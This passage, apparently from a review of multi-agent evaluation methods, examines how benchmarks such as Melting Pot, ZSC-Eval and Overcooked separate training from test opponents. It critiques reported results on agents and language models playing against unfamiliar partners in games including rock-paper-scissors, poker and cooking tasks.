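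- Give the model a record of an opponent's moves and ask it to name the strategy. If it can, it may be using remembered advice, although a model that fails to produce the name may still know a good reply.

A test with famous strategies can't distinguish recalling a known strategy from working out a reply to a new one. Recall is still a useful skill, and a player who recognises tit-for-tat should take advantage of it.

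### Melting Pot's protocol

Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, is designed to separate training from testing in games with many players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) builds each test scenario from a substrate and a background population of co-players that the tested agents never meet in training. The substrate is the physical setting, including the map, the objects and the rules for how the objects move.

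1. Developers train a group of agents, called the focal population, in the substrate. They can train for as long as they like and by any method, but never in a test scenario.
2. For each scenario, the testers fill some of the player slots with focal agents and the rest with background agents.
3. The agents play without any further training, though they can use what they have seen so far in the episode.
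4. The score is the average reward of the focal agents.

If cᵢ is 1 when slot i holds a focal agent and 0 otherwise, m is the number of focal agents, and Rᵢ is the total reward of the player in slot i, the score is

(1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ · E[Rᵢ].

The expectation E averages over games and over which agents fill the slots. If six focal agents earn 10 points each and two background agents earn 30 each, the score is 10, although the average over all eight players is 15.

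Focal agents are the majority in "resident" scenarios and the minority among background agents in "visitor" scenarios. In the game Clean Up, for example, players earn points by eating fruit, which grows poorly unless someone cleans a river. A resident scenario can test whether the focal agents still do well when a few newcomers eat without cleaning. A visitor scenario can test whether the focal agents fit in with a population that takes turns cleaning.

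The testers draw the agent for each slot independently, so developers can't rely on getting one agent trained to clean and another trained to eat. Another mode fills every slot with copies of a single agent, to test what happens if everyone behaves the same way. Leibo and colleagues note that this mode needs no background population and so doesn't have to test generalisation.

A score from a resident scenario depends partly on how focal agents treat one another. *Melting Pot Contest*, by Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, reports on a competition based on the suite. Its *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how one of the top six teams had its hand-coded agents recognise one another in a game about claiming territory. The agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, and treated any neighbour that did not perform it as a stranger. This was a sensible strategy, but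 it identified strangers by the missing sequence rather than by how they played. Visitor scenarios with a single focal agent avoid this problem because the agent has no teammates to recognise.

The contest also shows how hard it is to keep a test group unseen. Teams developed their agents with feedback from 22 public scenarios, and the organisers created 51 new ones for the final test. All came from the same distribution, so the results support a same-source claim. But during a ten-day practice phase, teams could see their scores on a small sample of held-out scenarios and adjust their agents. Unless the organisers left those scenarios out of the final test, part of the test group also served as a validation group. Each team could enter up to three submissions in the final test and was ranked by its best score, which favours lucky scores.

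Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) have a less obvious overlap in *Melting Pot 2.0*, which expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. They state that they did not use the generalisation score to choose their training settings, but one measure they did use was how well an agent learned when it trained directly in a test scenario. Their choice therefore still depended on the test co-players, although this is much milder than selecting on the test score.

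To compare scenarios, Agapiou and colleagues rescale the scores so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. They intended the worst to be an agent that acts at random and the best to be an exploiter, here an agent trained directly in the scenario. Rescaled scores are less informative when these two agents don't perform as intended. In 16 scenarios, the first exploiter did no better than the random agent, and the researchers replaced it with a stronger one in only five of these. In another scenario, the random agent beat every other agent because it stayed out of its competent partners' way. In the game Coins, the random agent did so badly that all the others received high rescaled scores, although none had learned to cooperate.

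### Choosing test partners by their best responses

ZSC-Eval, the toolkit by Wang and colleagues, addresses a different weakness of test groups, which is that many partners may call for the same reply. It builds a group in five steps:

1. Create a random reward function by adding bonuses or penalties for a few events to the game's normal reward. In Overcooked, a partner might earn extra points for handling plates, for example. Limits on the bonuses and penalties exclude partners that would sabotage the game.
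2. Train a partner on this reward together with a second agent that receives only the normal reward. The second agent becomes an approximate best response to the first.
3. Count how often each type of event occurs when the two play together, and use the counts as a description θ of the best response.
4. From the many candidates, select a group of partners whose best responses differ as much as possible.
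5. Add earlier checkpoints of the selected partners, with which a best response earns about half as much, so that the group also includes less skilled players.

The fourth step measures the variety of a group by the determinant of a matrix K, where Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ. With two types of event, if two partners both have best responses with counts of (10, 0), every entry of K is 100 and the determinant is 0, so the second partner adds no variety. If the counts are (10, 0) and (0, 10), the determinant is 10,000. There are usually too many groups to check them all, so the toolkit samples groups with probability proportional to their determinants and keeps the best one it finds.

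The determinant also grows when the best responses do more of the same things. Doubling both sets of counts to (20, 0) and (0, 20) raises it to 160,000, although the two best responses differ in kind no more than before. Selection with raw counts therefore favours partners whose best responses have higher counts.

For each partner, Wang and colleagues divide the agent's score by the best response's score. They then drop the top and bottom quarters of these ratios and average the rest, which makes the result less sensitive to extreme values but can hide complete failures. If an agent reaches 90% of the best response's score with six partners and 0% with two others, its trimmed average is 90%, while its plain average is 67.5%. Wang and colleagues recommend also reporting the spread of the middle half, but in this example that spread could be zero as well.

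A varied test group can also favour one method over another. ZSC-Eval compares several training methods, including HSP, which trains agents with partners that pursue hidden reward functions. ZSC-Eval's test partners also pursue modified rewards, so they may be more similar to HSP's training partners than to those of the other methods.

### New opponents lead to new situations

Melting Pot keeps the physical setting the same in training and testing, so that any drop in score comes from the new co-players. But new co-players also change which situations arise. For example, a partner in a cooking game who leaves plates in unusual places may confuse an agent that could have coped with the same partner in a tidy kitchen. The agent then fails because it has never seen a kitchen in that state, not because it misjudged its partner.

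*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights up a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. If Bob trained with an Alice who always pressed the same button, he has seen only two bulbs and may fail when a new Alice presses another. A Bob who trained with a randomly acting Alice had seen all the bulbs, and he guessed perfectly with all ten new Alices without needing to learn anything about them.

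To find out how much this matters in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents for each kitchen layout, each with copies of itself. They then repeated the training, but at regular intervals they had every pair of agents play together and saved every tenth situation. Each agent still trained only with copies of itself, but started from these saved situations. It could therefore learn to handle the situations that unfamiliar partners create without learning those partners' habits.

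The table shows average scores when an agent plays with a copy of itself and with the other nine agents. The first three layouts are from the original Overcooked, and the last two are from Gessler and colleagues' new version.

| Layout | Normal training: copy | Normal training: strangers | Saved situations: copy | Saved situations: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forced Coordination** | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
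| **Coordination Ring** | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| **Demo Cook Simple** | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |
| **Test Time Simple** | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |

In Forced Coordination, the saved situations almost eliminated the loss from playing with strangers. Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures with new partners in the original Overcooked are mostly due to unfamiliar situations, and that the game is therefore unsuitable for testing coordination. That conclusion is too strong for Coordination Ring, where the difference between playing with copies and playing with strangers fell by only 40%, from 118 points to 71. The layout allows two equally good strategies, and partners following different ones could explain some of the remaining difference.

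In the new layouts, each cook sees only part of the kitchen, and only one of the two can see which recipe to make. In Test Time Simple, the cooks have to agree on signals during the game by observing which deliveries succeed, and they lose points for wrong deliveries. Practising from the saved situations helped very little in this layout, so a low score with strangers there is better evidence of a coordination problem.

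The experiment identifies a cause of failure, but its scores don't measure how agents would do with entirely new partners, because the saved situations came from games between the same pairs that Gessler and colleagues later tested. Leaving two of the ten agents out of the saved games and testing the others with those two would fix this.

A more general way to separate the causes is to combine old and new opponents with old and new settings. Suppose an agent earns these scores:

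| | Familiar layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| **Training partners** | 200 | 120 |
| **New partners** | 180 | 40 |

The agent scores 200 with training partners in the familiar layout. Its score falls by 80 when only the layout is new, and by 20 when only the partners are new. If the two effects added up, the agent would score 100 with new partners in the new layout. It scores only 40, so the additional 60-point loss is due to the combination. A researcher who measured only the 200 and the 40 could not tell how much each change contributed. Jing and colleagues' 2026 benchmark tests new partners in both familiar and new layouts, but not training partners in new layouts.

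A change of setting can undo a strategy's advantage even if the opponents stay the same. In Harper and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournaments, the 64-entry table had the highest average score when no moves were flipped. When they ran the tournament with the same programs but flipped 5% of moves, the table dropped out of the top 15.

A new partner can create unfamiliar situations even in a familiar layout, so researchers can apply the same method to starting positions. They record games with new partners, then have the agent resume from random points in those games with a training partner. If the agent fails, the situation alone is enough to cause the failure. They also start games with new partners from familiar positions. These games soon reach unfamiliar positions, so the first few moves are the most informative.

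This problem is smaller in Kuhn poker, where an agent will usually encounter all 12 decision points in training. But an agent that uses the history of a session can still face a sequence of past hands that it did not see in training.

### Models of people as test partners

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often substitute a program trained to imitate recorded human play. If the agent under test also trained with such a program, the two imitation programs have to be trained on recordings of different people. Otherwise they are little more than two training runs on the same data.

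Recorded human games should be divided by person rather than by game, because a person's habits carry over from one game to the next. Two people who played together should also go on the same side, since each player's moves are partly responses to the other's. Each side then has little data. The original Overcooked recordings contain only about 16 games per layout, according to Jing and colleagues, so an even split gives each model about eight games per layout.

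Even a clean division supports only a claim about how well an agent plays with imitations of people. The training and test imitations learn by the same method and may share its flaws, such as getting stuck in situations the recordings don't cover, as Shih and colleagues' stand-ins did. An agent could learn to work around a stuck partner in training and score higher for it in the test, although it would rarely need this skill with a person.

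Comparison with real people can show whether artificial stand-ins are good enough for a particular purpose. Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by how well their agents played with people in two Overcooked layouts, then ranked them again using three kinds of artificial partner. The table gives the rank correlation with the human results, where 1 means an identical order.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
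|---|---|---|
| **ZSC-Eval partners** | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| **Imitations of people** | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| **Agents trained by self-play** | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Self-play agents were clearly the worst substitute for people in Counter Circuit. The evidence that ZSC-Eval's partners are better than imitations is weaker. Both gave the same ranking in Coordination Ring, and in Counter Circuit the ranking from imitations differed from the ranking from people only by swapping the methods in first and third place. These correlations also measure only the order of the methods, so a substitute can rank agents correctly and still give a poor estimate of how well any of them would play with a person.

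### A checklist for dividing opponents

- **Claim:** Name the source of the training opponents and the source of the test opponents, and limit the conclusion to the sources tested.
- **Split:** Set aside whole opponents. For claims about new kinds of opponent, keep all versions and checkpoints of a program on the same side.
- **Choices:** Use a separate validation group to choose settings and checkpoints, and run the final test once.
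- **Population:** If some opponents appear in both training and testing, report the scores against the others separately.
- **Memory:** State what the agent and its opponents keep between sessions.
- **Prior knowledge:** For language models, include newly generated opponents whose strategies cannot have been in the pretraining data.
- **Situations:** Test old and new opponents in both old and new settings.
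- **People:** Divide human recordings by person, and check the results with real people before making claims about them.

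## How well agents have done against opponents they had not met

In 2023, Lanctot and colleagues measured how much worse an agent does against new opponents. They used a reinforcement learning algorithm called IMPALA to train a neural network against their population of 43 rock-paper-scissors bots. The network won about 220 points in a 1,000-round match against bots from its training. They then trained it against 33 of the bots and tested it against the other ten, and repeated this with 50 different sets of ten. It averaged only 120 to 130 points against the left-out bots.

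### What the 43 bots showed

These two scores can be compared without rescaling. Over 50 splits, each bot is left out about 12 times, so the left-out bots are on average about as easy to beat as the whole population. The drop of more than 40% is therefore a generalisation gap and not a difference in how hard the opponents are to beat.

The gap would probably be larger for new kinds of bot, because some bots in the population are closely related. Greenberg, for example, extends Iocainebot, which won the first competition. Markov5 and Markovbails have almost identical average scores, and when one is left out, the other is in the training set 79% of the time.

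A separate experiment helps explain the gap. Lanctot and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move of 30 bots from the history of a match, then tested it on the other 13. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over ten splits.

| | Against a training bot | Against a left-out bot |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting a training bot** | 69.1% | 67.4% |
| **Predicting a left-out bot** | 57.8% | 55.7% |

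The network's accuracy falls by 11 to 12 percentage points when the bot it is predicting is new, but by only about 2 when that bot's rival is new. New rivals lead to new histories, so the network predicts fairly well in unfamiliar situations. Its predictions are much worse for unfamiliar strategies, but still far better than guessing, which is right a third of the time.

Lanctot and colleagues narrowed the gap slightly by also training the playing network to name the bot it was facing. This raised its score against left-out bots by 11 to 16 points a match, depending on how long it had trained. None of the names belonged to a left-out bot, so the names themselves can't have helped. Learning to tell bots apart may have made the network extract more from the history, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

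Agents trained without the bots using R-NaD, an algorithm that seeks an equilibrium, scored within about 10 points of zero, as an equilibrium policy would. Standard reinforcement learning agents that trained only against a copy of themselves averaged at most 18 points.

Contextual regret minimisation, a much simpler method, did better against new bots than any of these, including the network that had practised against 33 others. Like CFR, it shifts towards the moves that would have earned most, but it does so during a match and takes recent history into account. The best version had never trained against the bots, yet it averaged 165 points a match and lost only 16 to the bot it did worst against. Lanctot and colleagues picked it from 16 versions using the same 43 bots, but this choice hardly affects the average, because all 12 versions that took the previous round into account scored about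 157 or more. The four that ignored it scored 48 to 67.

The highest-scoring learning agent in the 2023 study scored 258, and its worst loss was 11. It trained against all 43 bots and a copy of itself, so its score measures only how well it played against opponents it had met in training.

### Language models against the same bots

Lanctot and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a family of language models that had no training in the game. Each model predicted the opponent's next move from a record of the match so far, and the agent played the move that would beat it. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 201 points a match.

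Two-thirds of those winnings came from six very predictable bots, including one that always plays rock. The model lost to 15 bots, though never by more than 46 points. A version with 7 billion parameters averaged almost as much, at 199 points, but lost by 165 to its toughest opponent. The extra size mainly reduced losses to strong players, which the average scores don't show.

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against the same 43 bots. They used Gemma 3, an open model from Google, in the same way as Chinchilla, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs that play the game. In each of 20 rounds, Gemini wrote a program to beat a mixture of its earlier programs, weighted by an equilibrium among them. The programs never trained against the 43 bots. The table compares them with neural networks trained by the same scheme and with two agents from 2023.

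| Agent | Average points per match | Loss to worst bot |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters (2023)** | 201 | 46 |
| **Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters** | 193 | 67 |
| **Contextual regret minimisation (2023)** | 165 | 16 |
| **Programs revised when they lost, rivals' code shown** | 160 | 38 |
| **Programs written once, rivals described in words** | 130 | 67 |
| **Programs revised when they lost, rivals described in words** | 99 | 32 |
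| **Programs improved by an evolutionary search** | 51 | 25 |
| **Neural networks trained by the same scheme** | −109 | 423 |

Of the four program methods, the evolutionary search optimised its programs most heavily. It had the lowest average score, but its worst loss was also the smallest. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak programs get little weight in the equilibrium mixture, so the search favours programs that can withstand strong ones. The resulting programs are hard to beat but miss many points they could have won against weak bots.

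The language models may have had an advantage, because the bots' code has been public for years and could have been in their training data. The neural networks started without that knowledge, which may partly explain why they did so badly. The results don't separate knowledge of these particular bots from a general ability to spot patterns. Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are well behind the best models of late 2026, so their scores are not an upper limit for language models.

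*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared people with language models, using 15 bots, some of which adapt to their opponent, and records of 411 people playing against them. It fitted programs to the choices of both and concluded that the leading language models represent their opponents in a more sophisticated way than people do.

Language models can also do well against strong bots without modelling them. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) used a prompting method to make a model's choices more random, and the model's average score was close to zero against ten bots designed to exploit patterns. The model couldn't have adapted to the bots because it saw none of the match history, which they saw in full. The result therefore shows only that random play protected it.

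### Learning a reply for each kind of opponent

In *OPtions as REsponses* (2020), Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues asked whether agents that had only played one another could beat specialists they had never met. They turned rock-paper-scissors into a grid game called Running With Scissors. Two players walk around collecting rocks, papers and scissors, and each sees only a small area nearby. When one player tags the other, the game ends and the items each has collected determine the score. A good player finds out what its opponent is collecting, then collects the items that beat it.

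The held-out opponents were 12 agents that had each earned extra reward for collecting one of three types of item, with four agents per type. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents learned to beat these specialists when they trained directly against them. The same kinds of agent scored barely above zero against the specialists when they had trained only against one another.

OPRE, the researchers' own agent, did much better. It has 16 ways of playing, each meant as a response to one kind of hidden situation. During training, it learns to sort situations using what the opponent could see, but during a test it has to guess the kind of situation from its own observations. This separates choosing the wrong response from carrying out the right one badly, two mistakes that are mixed together in an ordinary agent.

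Access to the opponent's view during training was not enough to produce OPRE's result. An ordinary agent that used the same information to estimate its chances still failed against the specialists. An agent with the extra task of predicting opponents' inventories also fell well short of OPRE.

A version of OPRE trained more directly to maximise its reward was the best agent in training against the specialists, but it generalised less well than the standard version. Choosing between the two by their training scores would therefore have selected the one that did worse against new opponents.

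OPRE won most of its games against the specialists but scored much less than agents trained to exploit them. Each player starts with one item of each type, and the score depends on how lopsided both inventories are. Suppose the opponent holds 10 rocks, 1 paper and 1 scissors. An agent with 1 rock, 10 papers and 1 scissors wins about 79 points, while one with 3 rocks, 5 papers and 3 scissors also wins but scores only about 27. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that OPRE had learned to be cautious because its training opponents, unlike the specialists, could punish a lopsided inventory.

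The researchers had tuned all the agents' settings on the task of exploiting the specialists, so the specialists were not completely new to the experiment. They also represent only three strategies, so the result provides little evidence about how the agents would do against more complicated opponents.

OPRE's advantage has not carried over reliably to other games. In *Bidirectional Distillation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested it with unfamiliar co-players in five Melting Pot games. They scaled the results in each scenario so that the worst of six methods scored 0 and the best scored 1. OPRE scored 0.75 to 1 in Coins but 0 to 0.29 in a version of the prisoner's dilemma.

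Feng and colleagues' own method, BiDist, scored at least 0.96 in all 25 scenarios. It trains agents alongside imitations of their past selves, and periodically pushes the imitations to behave as differently as possible from the agents. Without that push, BiDist did poorly in the one game where they tested its parts separately. This suggests that co-players are more helpful in training if they do things the agents don't already do. But a score near 1 means only that BiDist did about as well as the best of the six methods, which could still be far from the best possible play.

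Variety is hard to measure. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) introduced expected action variation, which estimates how differently the members of a population act. The paper showed that population size and differences in agents' training settings can affect this variety. Like Hamming distance, however, expected action variation doesn't measure whether an agent needs to respond differently to different co-players.

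### More games against fixed opponents

A more recent experiment changed how often an agent met varied opponents but kept the opponents the same. Ananda Kumar (2026), in *ALPHA-KITTEN*, trained agents to play Exploding Kittens, a card game in which a player who draws an exploding card without a Defuse card loses. Training began against a pool of fixed opponents, and a snapshot of the agent joined the pool every 10,000 games, so agents increasingly played against their own past versions.

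Ananda Kumar compared five training recipes. Recipes A and A-plus used the same 30 fixed opponents, including a random player, a rule-based bot and agents trained by five different algorithms. They differed in one setting: A-plus forced the choice of a fixed opponent 40% of the time and otherwise selected opponents as usual. B-grpo and B-ppo used 26 agents from a single algorithm, and D used only the random player.

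The table shows how the best agents from each recipe did against four outside opponents, two of which were the open language models Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. The last column gives their average rank when the top 20 trained agents played one another, where 1 is best.

| Recipe | Games against fixed opponents, end of training | Wins against language models | Wins against rule-based bot | Wins against random player | Average rank among trained agents |
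|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A-plus** | 58% | 92.7% | 97.3% | 93.9% | 17.7 |
| **B-grpo** | 31% | 88.4% | 93.2% | 89.6% | 5.4 |
| **D** | 3% | 87.6% | 94.8% | 90.2% | 10.0 |
| **B-ppo** | 28% | 87.0% | 91.0% | 85.9% | 18.0 |
| **A** | not recorded | 85.2% | 95.4% | 89.7% | 14.0 |

A-plus did best against all four outside opponents but ranked near the bottom against the other trained agents. Ananda Kumar suggests that an agent that trains mostly against itself learns to beat strong opponents that play similarly, while training against fixed opponents prepares it for unfamiliar play. The paper describes this explanation as untested.

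Extra games against fixed opponents, many of them weak, may instead have simply made A-plus better at beating weak players. All four outside opponents are weak. Qwen3-30B won exactly half its games against the random player, and Gemma-4-31B won 66%. A-plus had not met the trained agents from other recipes either, and it did badly against them.

Familiarity with opponents may also have distorted the ranking among trained agents. Nine of the 20 came from a single B-grpo training run, so each of them played eight of its 19 matches against earlier or later versions of itself, and had probably trained against some of the earlier ones.

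Only the language models were new to A-plus, since its training pool included the random player and the rule-based bot. The clearest comparison is between A-plus and A, whose results against the language models differ by 7.5 percentage points. That gap is too large to be chance in individual games, but each recipe had only one random seed, and the three A-plus agents are checkpoints from the same run. Exposure to fixed opponents also doesn't predict the other results well. Recipe D had almost no such exposure by the end of training, and its only fixed opponent was the random player, yet it did at least as well as A against the language models.

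None of these agents received a record of earlier games against the same opponent, so the advantage of A-plus comes from a better fixed policy rather than better adaptation.

### Strategies written by language models

A training pool can also grow by adding strong new opponents. *Beyond Static Evaluation* does this with FAMOU, which uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program that plays capture-the-flag with teams of three. Whenever FAMOU finds a new best program, it adds that program to the opponents that later ones must beat. It also gives more weight to the hardest opponent, and replays promising programs 20 times against each opponent instead of relying on three games.

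The comparison used five opponents seen during development and five unseen ones, all hand-written strategies or built-in bots. FAMOU and two rival systems each made 400 rounds of changes, using one of two language models. The table shows the share of games won, averaged over three runs.

| System | Language model | Seen opponents | Unseen opponents | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FAMOU** | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.743 | 0.617 | 0.126 |
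| **FAMOU** | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.776 | 0.530 | 0.246 |
| **ShinkaEvolve** | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.780 | 0.342 | 0.438 |
| **ShinkaEvolve** | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.523 | 0.335 | 0.188 |
| **OpenEvolve** | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.688 | 0.312 | 0.376 |
| **OpenEvolve** | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.452 | 0.262 | 0.190 |

With DeepSeek, FAMOU and ShinkaEvolve did about equally well against the seen opponents, but FAMOU won almost twice as often against the unseen ones. Both systems faced the same two groups, so a harder unseen group can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that ShinkaEvolve's programs depended more on familiar opponents than FAMOU's did.

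The pattern is less clear with Gemini. FAMOU again won the most games against unseen opponents, but its score fell more than those of the other two systems. Its score started much higher, so it could fall further.

The experiment doesn't establish that the growing opponent pool caused FAMOU's success. All the systems made the same number of changes, but FAMOU used more computation because it played additional games to evaluate them. The researchers also removed FAMOU's three features one at a time, in a single run each. Removing the 20-game evaluations lowered the overall score most, from 0.521 to 0.385, while removing the growing pool lowered it to 0.450. This score combines seen and unseen opponents, so it doesn't show which feature helped against unseen ones.

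Poor results may also come from evaluating programs on too few games. In an early test, scores from three games barely correlated with scores from 20 to 40 games. A system that selects programs using only three games will often keep a lucky one instead of a good one, and that program will do worse than expected against any opponent, familiar or new.

### Unfamiliar partners in Overcooked

Agents have had less success with unfamiliar partners. Jing and colleagues built the 2026 Overcooked benchmark ICRL4AHT to test whether a transformer can work out how to cooperate with a new partner during a session. They trained transformers on records of agents learning to play with 80 learned partners, then tested the transformers with four families of hand-written partners. Each test lasted 100 episodes, and the partner's policy stayed fixed throughout.

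They mainly tested two methods. Algorithm distillation, the technique behind In-Context Exploiter, trains a transformer to imitate how another agent improves. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learns to predict an expert's action from a record of earlier play. The table compares both methods' average scores with those of a random agent.

| Layout | Algorithm distillation | DPT | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
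| **Coord Simple** | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| **Coord Ring** | 13.0 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| **Test Simple** | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.4 |
| **Demo Simple** | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| **Demo Wide** | 5.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| **Test Wide** | −7.9 | −15.9 | 0.0 |
| **Asymmetric (new layout)** | 4.4 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| **Cramped (new layout)** | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

Jing and colleagues conclude that the methods often do worse than random play. This was true in three of the four comparisons on new layouts, but only in Test Wide on familiar layouts. Overall, the methods did about as well as random play on familiar layouts, still a poor result for agents trained for about 150 million steps.

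We can learn little about adaptation from the first four layouts in the table. With the most self-sufficient family of partners, both methods scored exactly 40 on all four, and the random agent scored between 35 and 40, so the partner evidently earned nearly all the points. With the two least helpful families, both methods scored exactly 0. An agent that kept out of the way might get the same results. Jing and colleagues don't report best-response scores for these partners, so it is unclear how much a better agent could have scored.

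The wide layouts are more informative. In Test Wide with the least helpful partners, algorithm distillation scored −18.0 and DPT scored −23.4, while the random agent scored 0. Both methods scored below zero because incorrect deliveries lose points. An agent could have avoided these penalties by learning to stop making deliveries, but neither method clearly improved over the 100 episodes.

Jing and colleagues tried several remedies:

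- They extended the history the transformer could see from 500 steps, or about five episodes, to 10,000. This helped somewhat in moderately difficult cases but did not reverse the failure in the hardest ones.
- They showed the transformer its partner's actions. For algorithm distillation, this raised the average from 8.1 to 9.0 on familiar layouts but lowered it from 2.6 to −0.5 on new ones.
- They tried larger networks and a recurrent network, which brought small or inconsistent gains.
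- They trained a network to maximise reward on the recorded data instead of imitating actions. It averaged 8.3 on familiar layouts and 3.4 on new ones, close to algorithm distillation.

A milder test paired the two main methods with held-out learned partners. Scores on familiar layouts were moderately better, but the agents still improved little during a session. The change in the source of partners therefore explains some of the low scores, but not the lack of adaptation.

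### Why poker agents adapted and cooking agents did not

These results differ sharply from those in poker, where hiding AlphaExploitem's history halved its winnings in Leduc hold'em. The two sets of experiments differ in many ways, and none of the studies changes only one of them. Still, some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

A shortage of training partners probably isn't the whole reason. The Overcooked agents learned from records with 80 partners, while AlphaExploitem trained against eight hand-written opponents and a changing collection of its past versions. Algorithm distillation can't be the whole reason either, because In-Context Exploiter used it with some success in poker, and the reward-maximising network did no better in Overcooked.

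The way agents gain experience may matter more. AlphaExploitem learned by playing, so it could see the results of misjudging an opponent and correct the mistake. With every method that Jing and colleagues tested, the agent learned from recordings of another agent, so it may never have seen the situations that its own mistakes create. Training an agent like AlphaExploitem by having it play with the 80 cooking partners would test this.

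Unfamiliar situations are a better-supported explanation, because new partners create them more often in Overcooked than new opponents do in Kuhn poker. Gessler and colleagues showed that practising from such situations greatly improved scores with new partners in several Overcooked layouts. But their agents were not in-context learners, so the experiment doesn't show that the same practice would make a transformer adapt.

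Poker may also provide clearer evidence about the other player. A hand of Kuhn poker lasts at most three actions and always ends with a win or a loss. In the cooking benchmark, each player sees only a 5 × 5 area, and the score changes only when someone delivers a dish. An agent can play an entire episode without learning whether a different approach would have worked. Showing the agent its partner's actions did not solve the problem, but the agent still can't tell from those actions how its partner would have responded to different behavior.

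Finally, a weak opponent raises an agent's score, while a weak partner lowers it. In poker, an agent can profit from many weak players by following a fixed habit, such as betting often. In a cooking game, a partner who contributes little leaves the agent more work, and making up for that may require a detailed plan. This difference follows from the rules of the games, but how much of the contrast it explains is unknown.

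A poker experiment could separate these explanations by changing the source of the opponents between training and testing, as the cooking benchmark did. Researchers could train a transformer on records of play against learned Leduc opponents, then test it against hand-written ones. If it still adapted, the change of source would be an unlikely explanation for the failure in Overcooked. If its play no longer improved during a session, the earlier poker successes probably depended on test opponents that resembled those from training.
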